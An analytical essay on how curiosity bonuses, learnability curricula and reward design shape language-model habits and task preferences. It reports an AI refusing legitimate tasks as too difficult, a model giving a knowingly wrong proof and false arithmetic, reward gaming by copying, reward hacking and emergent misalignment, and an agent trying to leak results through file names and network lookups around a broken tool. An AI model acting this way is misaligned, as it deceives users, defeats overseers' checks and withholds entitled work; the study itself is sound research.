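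A model can also earn a bonus for learning about the person it is talking to. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model to teach simulated students without telling it which of two learning styles each student preferred. After each exchange, a separate, frozen model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each style. In one version, the bonus was the rise in the probability of the student's true style, multiplied by a weight of 9. If a question to the student raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the teaching model earned 0.4 × 9, or 3.6.

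After about 10,000 training steps, the teacher learned to find out the student's preference in its first turn. When a language model judged pairs of conversations, this teacher beat one trained without the bonus 75 percent of the time on personalization, but only 40 percent of the time on overall quality. A version that rewarded the rise in log probability did about as well on personalization, winning 74 percent of comparisons, and better on quality, winning 57.5 percent. The students were simulated and had only two styles, so the experiment shows that a bonus can teach a model to ask a useful question, but not that it produces a general interest in people.

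Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding certainty without checking whether it was correct. The teacher trained this way did best with hands-on learners and worst with those who preferred stories. In one conversation, it kept suggesting hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was steering the frozen model toward classifying the student as one type. They attribute this mainly to the ordinary reward, which ignored the student's preferences, and saw similar behavior without the bonus. Still, the result shows that a model may be able to earn a bonus for reduced uncertainty by influencing the person or thing it is supposed to learn about.

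### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that bonuses of a certain form cannot change which policy is best. Wan and colleagues rely on a later extension of this result to agents with uncertain beliefs. The method, called potential-based shaping, gives each situation *s* a number *φ*(*s*), its potential. Moving from one situation to the next earns

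*γφ*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *φ*(*s*ₜ)

where *γ* is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a whole attempt of *T* steps, the discounted bonuses telescope, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel and leave

*γ*ᵀ*φ*(*s*_T) − *φ*(*s*₀)

The starting potential is the same for every attempt at a given task. If the final potential is zero, or if the task goes on forever and discounting shrinks the first term to zero, every policy gains or loses the same total, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

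Information gains have almost this form, with the log probability of the correct answer as the potential and a discount factor of 1, but they lack a final step that returns the potential to zero. Three attempts at the same question show the difference.

| Searches | Probability of the correct answer | Sum of the gains | Sum if the potential returns to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 |
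| One | 0.1, then 0.6 | 1.79 | 2.30 |
| Two | 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.6 | 1.79 | 2.30 |

The sum of the gains depends on where the attempt ends and not on the route, so splitting one good search into two earns nothing extra. Even if all three attempts gave the same correct answer, the two that searched would earn 1.79 more for ending up better informed. The bonus of Wan and colleagues behaves similarly in a conversation that ends. Without discounting, the rises in probability add up to the final probability of the student's true style minus the initial one.

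In the last column, the bonuses remaining at any point in the attempt add up to minus the current potential, whatever the model does next. They act like a baseline, so they leave the expected update unchanged in methods that add up all future rewards. They can still speed up learning in methods that estimate some of those rewards. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) uses a potential based on information to train search agents and reports an average exact-match score 11.8 percent higher than with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. A model that learns faster may acquire a habit of searching sooner, but if the bonus meets the theorem's conditions, the best policy searches only as much as the task itself rewards.

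Normalization changes the result again. Wang and colleagues subtract the group's average gain from each turn's gain and divide by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the single search in the table earns 1.29, but the two searches together earn 0.79 because the average is subtracted twice. A positive average therefore discourages extra queries. When most queries mislead the model and the average is negative, a query that returns nothing useful earns a positive reward.

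Other bonuses do not telescope. Wan and colleagues compared a bonus for the rise in probability with one equal to the probability itself, minus what guessing would give. A teacher that already knew the student's style could receive the latter bonus at every turn, and models trained on it dragged out their conversations, unlike models trained on the rise in log probability. Another bonus on their list, often called information gain, measures how far beliefs move in any direction. If the probability of a style goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5, this bonus gives about 0.37 for the first change and 0.51 for the second, although the model ends where it began. A bonus for the rise in probability gives zero overall. Of the bonuses described here, information gain is the most likely to teach a model to seek surprises for their own sake.

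### Bonuses that fade out

Developers often reduce a bonus during training so that a model explores early and later uses what it has found. Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for the perplexity bonus. A bonus that never faded gave an average accuracy of 48.2 percent, the same as no bonus. Linear fading gave 48.7 percent, and a smoother curve gave 49.7 percent. Keeping the bonus strong at first and then removing it abruptly gave 50.6 percent.

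A habit learned from the bonus may persist after the bonus fades. In the choice example, a policy trained with *λ* equal to 1 learns to pick problems with a pass rate of 0.625. If *λ* then drops to 0, an always-solvable problem earns 0.375 more than one of these, and training pulls the policy toward it, but only if some attempts still pick it. If the policy picks the easy problem once in 100 attempts, about 15 percent of groups of 16 include that choice, compared with 1.6 percent if it does so once in 1,000. The puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that a choice this rare may never recover within an ordinary run.

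Whether a habit survives after the bonus fades should therefore depend on how firmly the policy learned it, how long training continues without the bonus, and whether the habit has a downside. A habit of searching when uncertain would probably survive because it still leads to better answers. A habit of opening irrelevant pages should weaken if it uses up a limited number of turns, but could remain if extra turns carry no penalty.

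### One model that invents problems and solves them

A learnability bonus can shape a policy directly when the policy writes the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model both proposes tasks and solves them. When proposing, it sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one. Each task involves a short program, its input and its output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. Python runs the program to check that the task is valid and to grade the solver's answers. Training updates the same weights for both roles.

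The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the training program has the solver attempt the task several times and measures the share of successes, *m*. The proposer's reward is

0 if *m* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *m* otherwise

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for learnability, but it peaks at a pass rate below one half. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it gets right four times earns 0.5. Very hard tasks are risky for the proposer, because it earns nothing if the solver fails every time. With eight attempts at a task whose true pass rate is *p*, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is greatest when *p* is about 0.26. If the proposer's habit carried over to other situations, the model should prefer problems it usually fails.

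*CompassPlay* (2026) argues that two tasks with the same pass rate can teach very different things, so its reward depends on more than difficulty. For each task that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all, the program computes how a small training step on a correct solution would change the solver's parameters. It then compares the direction of this change with the direction that would improve the solver on a set of reference problems. The more closely the two directions agree, the larger the proposer's reward. In the coding experiments, one 7-billion-parameter model again played both roles, and the proposer never saw the 32 mathematics problems used as the reference.

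This reward gave an average of 58.4 percent on three coding tests and 50.4 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent for the Absolute Zero reward. A control run that trained only the solver, with the same weights still writing the tasks, reached 55.0 percent on coding and 48.0 percent on mathematics. Small differences from the control mean little because it was run only once, but it shows that a model can go through the whole loop of proposing and solving without any reward for its proposals. Letting models trained with and without the proposer's reward choose problems freely would help separate the effect of that reward from the effect of the problems themselves.

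In a second set of experiments, a proposer learned to earn its reward by copying, although the reward was meant to track what the solver would learn. The proposer and solver were separate models, and the problems were theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and it was rewarded for proposing new theorems whose proofs would change the solver in a similar way to the original proof. The easiest way to do this was to repeat the original. By the 75th round of training, 96 percent of eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how different the new theorem was from the original brought the copying rate below 0.5 percent.

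It is much less clear whether a shared model would show the proposer's habit without the proposer prompt. The reward strengthens outputs that respond to instructions to invent a task. A policy can behave quite differently under other instructions, and in its solver role the model still has no choice of problem. A model could also learn to invent hard tasks without coming to want to work on them.

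However, both roles use the same weights, and writing tasks of the right difficulty may require the model to estimate its own chances of success, an ability it could use in other settings. The habit seems most likely to carry over when a user asks for an exercise, since that request resembles the proposer prompt. It seems less likely to carry over when the model chooses from a list, and even less likely when the model decides what to do next in an ordinary task. With separate models, as in the Lean experiments, developers could deploy only the solver, which would not have been trained on the proposer's reward.

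### Whether the reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, Alex Turner argues that a reward can shape a model's behavior without becoming the model's goal. He thinks reward is better understood as a signal that changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it. In his view, many researchers had assumed instead that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximize its reward.

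Turner's example is an AI that a person rewards for putting trash in a can. While the system earns its rewards, its network is processing trash and ways of picking it up, so the updates strengthen its responses to those things. The system does not have to think about the reward, just as it does not have to think about the color of the walls in its training room. Training selects for policies that earn high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal.

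Applied to intrinsic bonuses, the argument supports the second view's claim that a bonus can produce lasting behavior, since that is what reward does. But it weakens another part of that view, because it implies that one can't infer a model's goal from the name of the bonus. The teacher in Wan and colleagues' experiments may have come to value learning about students, or it may have learned to ask early on how they like to learn. If it asked again after a student had explained, that would suggest it had learned a simple routine.

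Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives the main reply in the comments on Turner's essay. He argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform simply trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first policy. Turner answers that agents do not try every possible action, so nothing guarantees that training will find the policy with the highest reward. Christiano doubts that limited exploration is enough to produce a system that cares about the task rather than the reward, unless the reward matches the task almost perfectly.

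Steve Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks an agent whose early rewards coincide with finishing tasks could come to want finished tasks, reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. He would soften Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Lukas Finnveden points out that if reward often differs slightly from every other plausible goal, an agent that reasons about reward can almost always earn slightly more of it. Byrnes agrees, other things being equal, but notes that details of the algorithm can favor a policy that earns slightly less. The disagreement extends to other algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of them.

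Finnveden's point suggests that the more often a simple routine fails to earn the bonus in training, the more the learned behavior should resemble information-seeking. Suppose some students state their preferred style at the start. Asking them about it earns no bonus and wastes a turn, so a policy that asks only when it is uncertain does better than one that always asks. A model trained on a narrow set of conversations could keep the routine, because there the routine would earn as much reward as curiosity.

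Pretraining complicates this view, and Turner acknowledges that he hadn't yet analyzed its effects. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about curiosity before it receives any bonus. If it sometimes writes that it is curious about something and then runs a search that earns a bonus, the update can make both the remark and the search more likely. The resulting model would talk and act as if it were curious, though the remark might have played no part in causing the search.

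*Two notions of a goal*, which discusses Turner's argument, distinguishes between learning from feedback and acting on what one has learned. A model whose training stops before deployment only acts on what it has learned. It no longer receives the bonus, so any seeking that remains comes from how its fixed weights respond to a given situation. If a model kept learning from a reward that included the bonus, its experiences after deployment could strengthen the habit of seeking or replace it.

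## The view that curricula leave habits by another route

A curriculum influences which behavior earns a reward, even though it doesn't reward a model for receiving half-solvable problems. Training strengthens whatever works on the problems the curriculum selects. A model that mostly gets puzzles with hidden clues should learn to look for clues, while one that never gets an impossible problem is under little pressure to learn when to stop. The third view is that such habits carry over into deployment, where they can look like curiosity or a taste for challenge. There is good evidence for some of these habits, but it is harder to tell how much of each comes from the selection of problems, since the same reward might teach a similar habit on problems picked at random.

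### Problems that hide information

Suppose a policy has to identify a hidden word. In 8 of 16 attempts it asks a question first, and 6 of those succeed. In the other 8 it guesses immediately, and 2 succeed. The average reward is 0.5, so the attempts that begin with a question have an average advantage of +0.25, and the immediate guesses average −0.25. The update makes asking more likely, although the reward contains no bonus for gathering information. A learnability curriculum would pick this problem because the policy solves it half the time.

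In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks that work this way. In twenty questions, Wordle and a murder mystery, the model has to uncover hidden information. In others, it searches a grid for ships or mines, works out the rule behind a changing row of cells, or finds which of several options has the highest average reward.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, attempt most tasks 20 times, using a setting that made its attempts vary. For each task, they paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one, which had failed or taken many more turns. They trained the model to imitate successful attempts and then to prefer the better attempt in each pair. Unlike the reinforcement learning described so far, this method collects all the attempts before updating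 the model, but both methods strengthen whatever distinguishes the better attempts.

After this training, the average success rate across the ten groups rose by 47 percent of its original level, and the model needed fewer turns. To test whether the improvement generalized, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the one they had left out. When they left out the task of finding the option with the highest reward, success on it still rose from 42 to 62 percent. Other left-out groups improved too, though the gain on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, was minimal. A habit of finding things out can therefore carry over to unfamiliar tasks, at least when those tasks also require it.

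These transfer results did not depend on a curriculum. Tajwar and colleagues tested one separately, and only on twenty questions. Their measure of a task's usefulness is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the average score. If scores were simply 1 or 0 and the pass rate were *p*, this would equal

√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

which is 0.33 at a pass rate of 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 3 at 0.1. Unlike learnability, the measure would therefore favor the hardest tasks that the model sometimes solves. In the actual test, the scores depended on how many turns the model took.

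To avoid measuring every task, the program sorted the topics into easy, medium and hard groups and kept a running average of the measure for each group. It picked the group with the highest average after adding an allowance that was larger for groups it had rarely tried. The allowance works like a curiosity bonus, but the selection program uses it and the model never receives it. After three rounds of 250 tasks each, the average success rate was 1.4 percent better than with random selection. The nature of the tasks evidently mattered much more than their order.

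*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), an earlier DeepMind paper, reported a similar ability in AdA, an agent that acts in a simulated world. The researchers tested AdA on 30 handwritten tasks held out of its training. Its scores rose over repeated trials, often at least as steeply as human players' scores did. An agent that improves this way has used its early trials to learn how a task works, but rising scores don't show whether it would keep exploring a task it had already mastered.

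Language models still explore poorly in some settings where exploring would help. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to search a hidden landscape and told them to get the highest score they could. Each landscape contained traps, which were mediocre solutions that were easy to find early. The first task had a tall, narrow hill among several low ones. The second used a tree in which some branches looked promising at first but did not lead to good solutions. In the third, models searched for settings of 15 true-or-false variables that satisfied as many hidden conditions as possible.

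The comparison for each task was a program of a few lines. The one for the hills, for example, spread 80 percent of its queries across the whole range and placed the rest near the best point it had found. The table gives average scores with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Task | GPT-5, one search | GPT-5, best of four searches of 12 queries | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden hills | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
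| Tree with misleading branches | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hidden conditions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 could have made the same queries in one search that it made in four. The large gain on the tree suggests that it commits to a branch too early and that starting over helps. Smaller models showed the same weakness, and allowing GPT-5 mini more reasoning lowered its scores on all three tasks. JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so their results are a poor guide to the best current systems. But the models they tested showed little sign of a strong tendency to seek information for its own sake, which should have led them to query unfamiliar regions more often and score higher.

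Tajwar and colleagues' training method also discouraged their model from seeking information for its own sake. An attempt that asked needless questions took more turns and tended to be the losing attempt in its pair. They use "curiosity" to mean gathering only the information a task requires, in contrast to bonuses that reward exploration regardless of the task.

Needless searching could survive in training that doesn't count turns. If attempts with many searches succeed more often, GRPO in its usual form reinforces every search in them, including those that found nothing. A model could then acquire a habit of searching more than its tasks require. This is a plausible source of terminal information-seeking, but none of these experiments tests for it. They provide evidence for a general and transferable form of instrumental information-seeking, but they don't measure which problems a model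 would choose.

### Training only on problems that have answers

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If every problem has an answer, a guess has some chance of earning a reward and a refusal has none. Training should therefore make refusals rarer, even on problems that the model almost always gets wrong.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how a model trained in this way responds to a question that has no answer. They had another model rewrite competition problems so that a necessary fact was missing, a condition was ambiguous or contradictory, or the question itself was gone. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average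 of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem no longer has a single solution, but a model that had gone through ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even before reinforcement learning, the models seldom did so. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, refused 30 percent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent after training on about 40,000 ordinary problems. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

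Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing those. The table shows refusal rates on two of the test sets (higher is better).

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
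| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, were unrelated to mathematics, so the models learned something fairly general. The smallest model was an exception and needed a mixture with 30 percent unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by as much as 10 points on a set of 40 contest problems.

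A short calculation helps explain both the effect and its cost. Let *u* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem has no answer, and let *p* be its chance of answering correctly if there is one. Refusing earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*. Refusing is therefore better when

*p* < *u*/(1 − *u*)

In ordinary training *u* is zero, so answering always does at least as well as refusing. Refusing is better when *p* is below about 0.11 if *u* is 0.1, and unless the model is certain to succeed if *u* is 0.5. A model that could recognize unanswerable problems perfectly would lose nothing by refusing them, but one that sometimes confuses them with hard problems will decline some it could have solved. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary problems dropped from about 55 to 45 percent when half the training problems were unanswerable.

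Shi and colleagues did not use a learnability curriculum, and it isn't clear that one would make the problem worse. If refusals earn no reward, the curriculum discards unanswerable problems, but training on them with GRPO would not have changed the model anyway.

A curriculum could still affect how often a model refuses to answer. It concentrates training on problems that the model fails about half the time, where a cautious model might well say that it doesn't know. That refusal scores 0 against an average of about 0.5, so training would make refusals less likely in the cases where the model has most reason to be unsure. If correct refusals were rewarded, the curriculum would instead encourage them, because it would select unanswerable problems that the model recognizes as unanswerable only some of the time. The reward determines whether the model learns to refuse more or less often, and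 the curriculum probably strengthens that effect.

Other experiments also point to the reward. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. Five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, almost never gave up on their own, however hard the game became. DeepSeek-R1, asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, eventually wrote an expression equal to 0.6 and claimed it equaled 0.3.

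Guan and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering now earns 2*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the pass rate, so refusing is better whenever *p* is below one half. A new reward alone can do little to teach refusal to a model that never refuses, and the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues illustrate why. The training program therefore also took failed attempts, replaced their endings with refusals, scored them 0 and added them to the group. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals fell from 65.5 to 7.0 percent.

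This reward should teach a model to abandon the harder half of the problems that a learnability curriculum supplies. It also encourages the model to estimate its own chances of success. A preference for learnable problems would require the same ability, so it could support either abandoning hard problems or seeking learnable ones.

Training can also teach a model to start again instead of stopping. *Re²* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that lets a model drop an unpromising line of reasoning and restart. On problems that the starting model could never solve, a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, often produced wrong answers backed by faulty reasoning. The model that could restart almost always withheld a final answer and tried again, so training can make a model more honest about failure and more persistent at the same time.

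*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared how long people and reasoning models spend on successful and failed attempts. On a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts at a given puzzle lasted longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. For the models, the failed attempts were longer. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. Among model attempts of equal length, the failed ones contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

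Training in extended reasoning, on problems that always reward more effort, can't fully explain this tendency. Wang also found it in DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out a separate chain of reasoning before answering. On a test of relational reasoning, the model's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. A model that hasn't found an answer may keep producing text because the problem contains no cue to stop.

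Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two extreme cases of persistence. In one, someone asked the model to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. The model soon noticed that the problem left something unspecified, but tried to prove the inequality anyway. It announced that it was giving up, then continued. It eventually settled on a trivial case with the free variables set to zero, reworked this approach 56 times, and confidently presented a wrong proof.

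In the other case, the model had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. It made 847 attempts to get around the fault, including attempts to write its results into file names and send them out through network lookups. It left the comment "This is getting desperate" in its code. In the end it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

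Anthropic's researchers present both cases as examples of internal signs of distress during repeated failure, and do not attribute either to a curriculum. Two transcripts are too few to show how often such behavior occurs, but they do help distinguish persistence from the belief that every problem has a solution. With the inequality, the model had already spotted the defect, so it did not persist simply because it thought the problem was well posed. With the broken tool, the question may well have had an easy answer, but the model did not accept that it couldn't reach it. A simpler explanation for both is that further attempts brought little or no penalty. If training rewards a late success as much as an early one and does not penalize effort, a model never gets more reward by stopping than by continuing.

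The evidence that ordinary training teaches models to treat problems as answerable is fairly strong, although the cause seems to be a reward that gives no credit for refusing. The evidence on persistence is more mixed. Neither habit implies a preference for hard problems, because someone else set the task in all these cases. Mythos Preview tends to pick harder tasks when it has a choice, but its behavior on tasks it can't finish neither explains nor confirms that tendency.

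### Selection and the choice between goals

The selection of problems can also affect which goal a policy learns. For example, if a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, then going to the cheese and going to the corner earn nearly the same reward. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and it will keep doing so when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the policy remains capable but pursues the wrong goal.

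Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask whether a better choice of mazes can prevent this. They select mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the policy's score. A policy that ignores the cheese has little regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't. A program that selects for high regret will therefore keep presenting mazes where the two goals lead to different behavior.

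They prove one result about each kind of training. If only 1 percent of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner, and scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore produce a policy with the wrong goal. If training instead brings the largest expected regret over all possible mazes within 0.01 of its minimum, the resulting policy scores within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of those mazes. This guarantee applies to ideal training, which real methods only approximate.

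The experiments used three small grid worlds: the maze with cheese in the corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. When the program drew mazes at random, the policy learned the wrong goal in the corner and keys worlds unless at least about 10 percent of the training mazes distinguished the goals. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough. When the program selected mazes by regret, 1 percent was also enough in the corner world, and sometimes much less. The most advanced method, which edited mazes and calculated the exact best score for each, taught the right goal in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 mazes distinguished the goals.

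More practical methods, which had to estimate the best score from past attempts, were less reliable. In the world with keys and chests, one of them did worse than random selection because its estimates were biased. Selection also can't make a kind of maze more common if it never appears, unless the program can create it by editing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had studied selection by learnability in this context, and suggest that it might also help. A simple calculation gives a reason to doubt that it would. Suppose a policy has mostly learned to go to the corner, and each attempt scores 1 if the policy reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

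| Maze | Pass rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cheese elsewhere, policy sometimes reaches it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Cheese elsewhere, policy never reaches it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 1 percent of the available mazes are of the second type and the rest are of the first, selecting in proportion to regret raises the second type's share to about 31 percent, while selecting in proportion to learnability raises it to only about 4 percent. Once the policy never reaches displaced cheese, a learnability curriculum gives those mazes no weight, just as it gives none to unsolvable mazes. Such a curriculum would help correct a wrong goal while the policy still sometimes follows the right one, but not after the policy has stopped following the right one entirely.

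The experiments use small simulated worlds and policies that learn from scratch, and the mouse never chooses its maze. They show that selection can determine which goal a policy pursues within its tasks, but not that a policy can acquire a goal about which tasks to have.

The comparison with language models is closer when the two goals are solving a coding problem and passing its tests. A model may learn either goal, and they differ when the tests have a flaw. Earning reward through such a flaw is called reward hacking. If a model exploits the flaw in half its attempts at a problem and fails in the rest, the problem has the highest possible learnability, so a curriculum would prioritize it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the mazes that distinguish the goals. If the reward is unreliable, selecting informative problems could reinforce the wrong goal.

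Such a lesson might have effects well beyond code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on a discovery by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. It gave answers of this kind 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had learned to write similar code in both cases, so the code alone could not explain the change in its behavior.

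*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before the training on insecure code. Removing those directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model without that training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effects vary a lot from question to question and that the model's internal activity before the training partly predicts them.

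In a harmless counterpart to the insecure-code experiments, a model that spends months of computing time on hard problems might become more like the people in its pretraining text who enjoy them, and might then choose hard problems when it could. This is the most plausible way a curriculum could produce a preference for learnable problems without rewarding it. The analogy is loose, however. The insecure-code experiments trained the model to copy fixed examples of bad conduct, whereas a curriculum supplies problems and leaves the conduct to the model. Their results also depended on how the training material was presented, and a list of mathematics problems does not usually suggest that the solver picked them for pleasure. If a preference did arise in this way, much of its content would come from a character the model had already learned in pretraining, and the curriculum would only have made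 that character more prominent.

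## What deployed models choose, and whether their assistant character explains it

According to the fourth view, a model that appears to like a challenge is behaving as its assistant character would. If the clever, curious people in its pretraining text enjoy hard problems, the assistant may pick hard problems too, whatever curriculum its developers used. Testing this first requires knowing what deployed models choose. Researchers measure revealed task preferences by having a model pick one of two tasks and then carry it out.

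### What Claude Mythos Preview picks

Anthropic first published an assessment of task preferences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 followed patterns in how people use Claude, such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 included harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic it chooses.

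In each trial, the model saw two tasks, was told the choice was entirely up to it, and had to complete the one it preferred. Comparing every possible pair would have taken about 6.5 million trials, so the researchers instead ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar win records. They then gave each task an Elo rating. A task rated 100 points above another should be chosen over it about 64 percent of the time, and a task rated 400 points above, about 91 percent. A language model also scored each task on seven scales, including difficulty, which ran from 0 for looking up a one-word answer to 10 for a research-level problem.

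The judge's scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. The models' strongest preference was for avoiding harmful tasks. The correlation between rating and difficulty seemed to grow with a model's capabilities, and it was highest for Mythos Preview. Only Mythos Preview had a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency.

However, difficult tasks in this collection also tended to be novel (a correlation of 0.76) and complex (0.83). If only complexity influenced a model's choices, and had a correlation of 0.5 with them, difficulty would still show a correlation of about 0.4 (0.83 × 0.5). Anthropic's researchers therefore interpret the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones, which seems right.

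Follow-up tests support that reading. Mythos Preview often chose to invent languages, but it liked inventing musical, mathematical or ecological systems just as much, which suggests that languages were not a special interest. The language task appealed to it much less when reduced to writing a simple vocabulary list. In one comparison, the model chose designing an art experience about an animal's sensory world over designing a low-cost water filter, although it recognized that the filter was more useful.

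These favorites don't look much like the problems in a learnability curriculum. Among the highest-rated tasks were helping a worried owner understand a dog's blood tests, describing the model's closest equivalent to having a word on the tip of its tongue, and analyzing whether an employee should report misconduct in a drug trial. No program could simply mark these answers right or wrong, so the model has no pass rate on them in the usual sense. Anthropic's researchers conclude that Mythos Preview prefers open-ended problems that cross disciplines and dislikes simple, well-scoped ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, leaned more toward debugging and mathematical proofs, which are closer to the problems in such curricula, but its choices correlated more weakly with difficulty.

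The preferences were fairly stable when the researchers changed the wording. They tried a casual version in which the model didn't have to do the task, one in which other agents would complete whatever it left, and versions that asked for the most enjoyable or engaging task. The correlations between the resulting ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. When they asked which task would be most helpful, the correlation with the model's ordinary preferences fell to 0.48, so its choices reflect more than an estimate of what would help people most.

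The researchers also used probes, which measure how strongly a model's internal activity represents a concept, to look for emotions associated with the preferred tasks. In four Claude models, higher task ratings correlated with stronger representations of high-energy emotions (0.35 to 0.43). The correlations with how pleasant the emotions were were much weaker (−0.14 to 0.22). In Mythos Preview, "awestruck" and "amazed" were most closely associated with preferred tasks, and "indifferent" had the strongest negative association. These results are consistent with a model representing some tasks as more engaging than others, but they don't show that the model enjoys them.

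### When the model's reports and choices disagree

Eleos AI Research, an outside organization that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, got a different result. It held 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview and ran automated tests that compared the model's stated preferences with its choices. According to Anthropic's card, the model's stated task preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. Mythos Preview tended to state a preference for complex and creative tasks but did not choose them over simple and concrete ones.

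This finding counts against treating the correlation with difficulty as evidence of a preference for challenge. The two sets of tests may have used different tasks and presented the choice differently. Eleos also tested versions from before the end of training, while Anthropic generally tested the final model. A correlation across 3,600 tasks can also come largely from tasks at the extremes. A model that avoids one-word lookups but is indifferent among all other tasks would show a positive correlation with difficulty, but it would show none in a set without such trivial tasks.

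Several people who used Mythos Preview inside Anthropic described cases in which it gave up on a task, claimed that the task was too difficult, and refused to continue even after several exchanges. Anthropic's researchers think these may be more than isolated incidents. The model also made 847 attempts to get around a broken tool, so its preference for difficult tasks does not seem to directly determine whether it persists or gives up.

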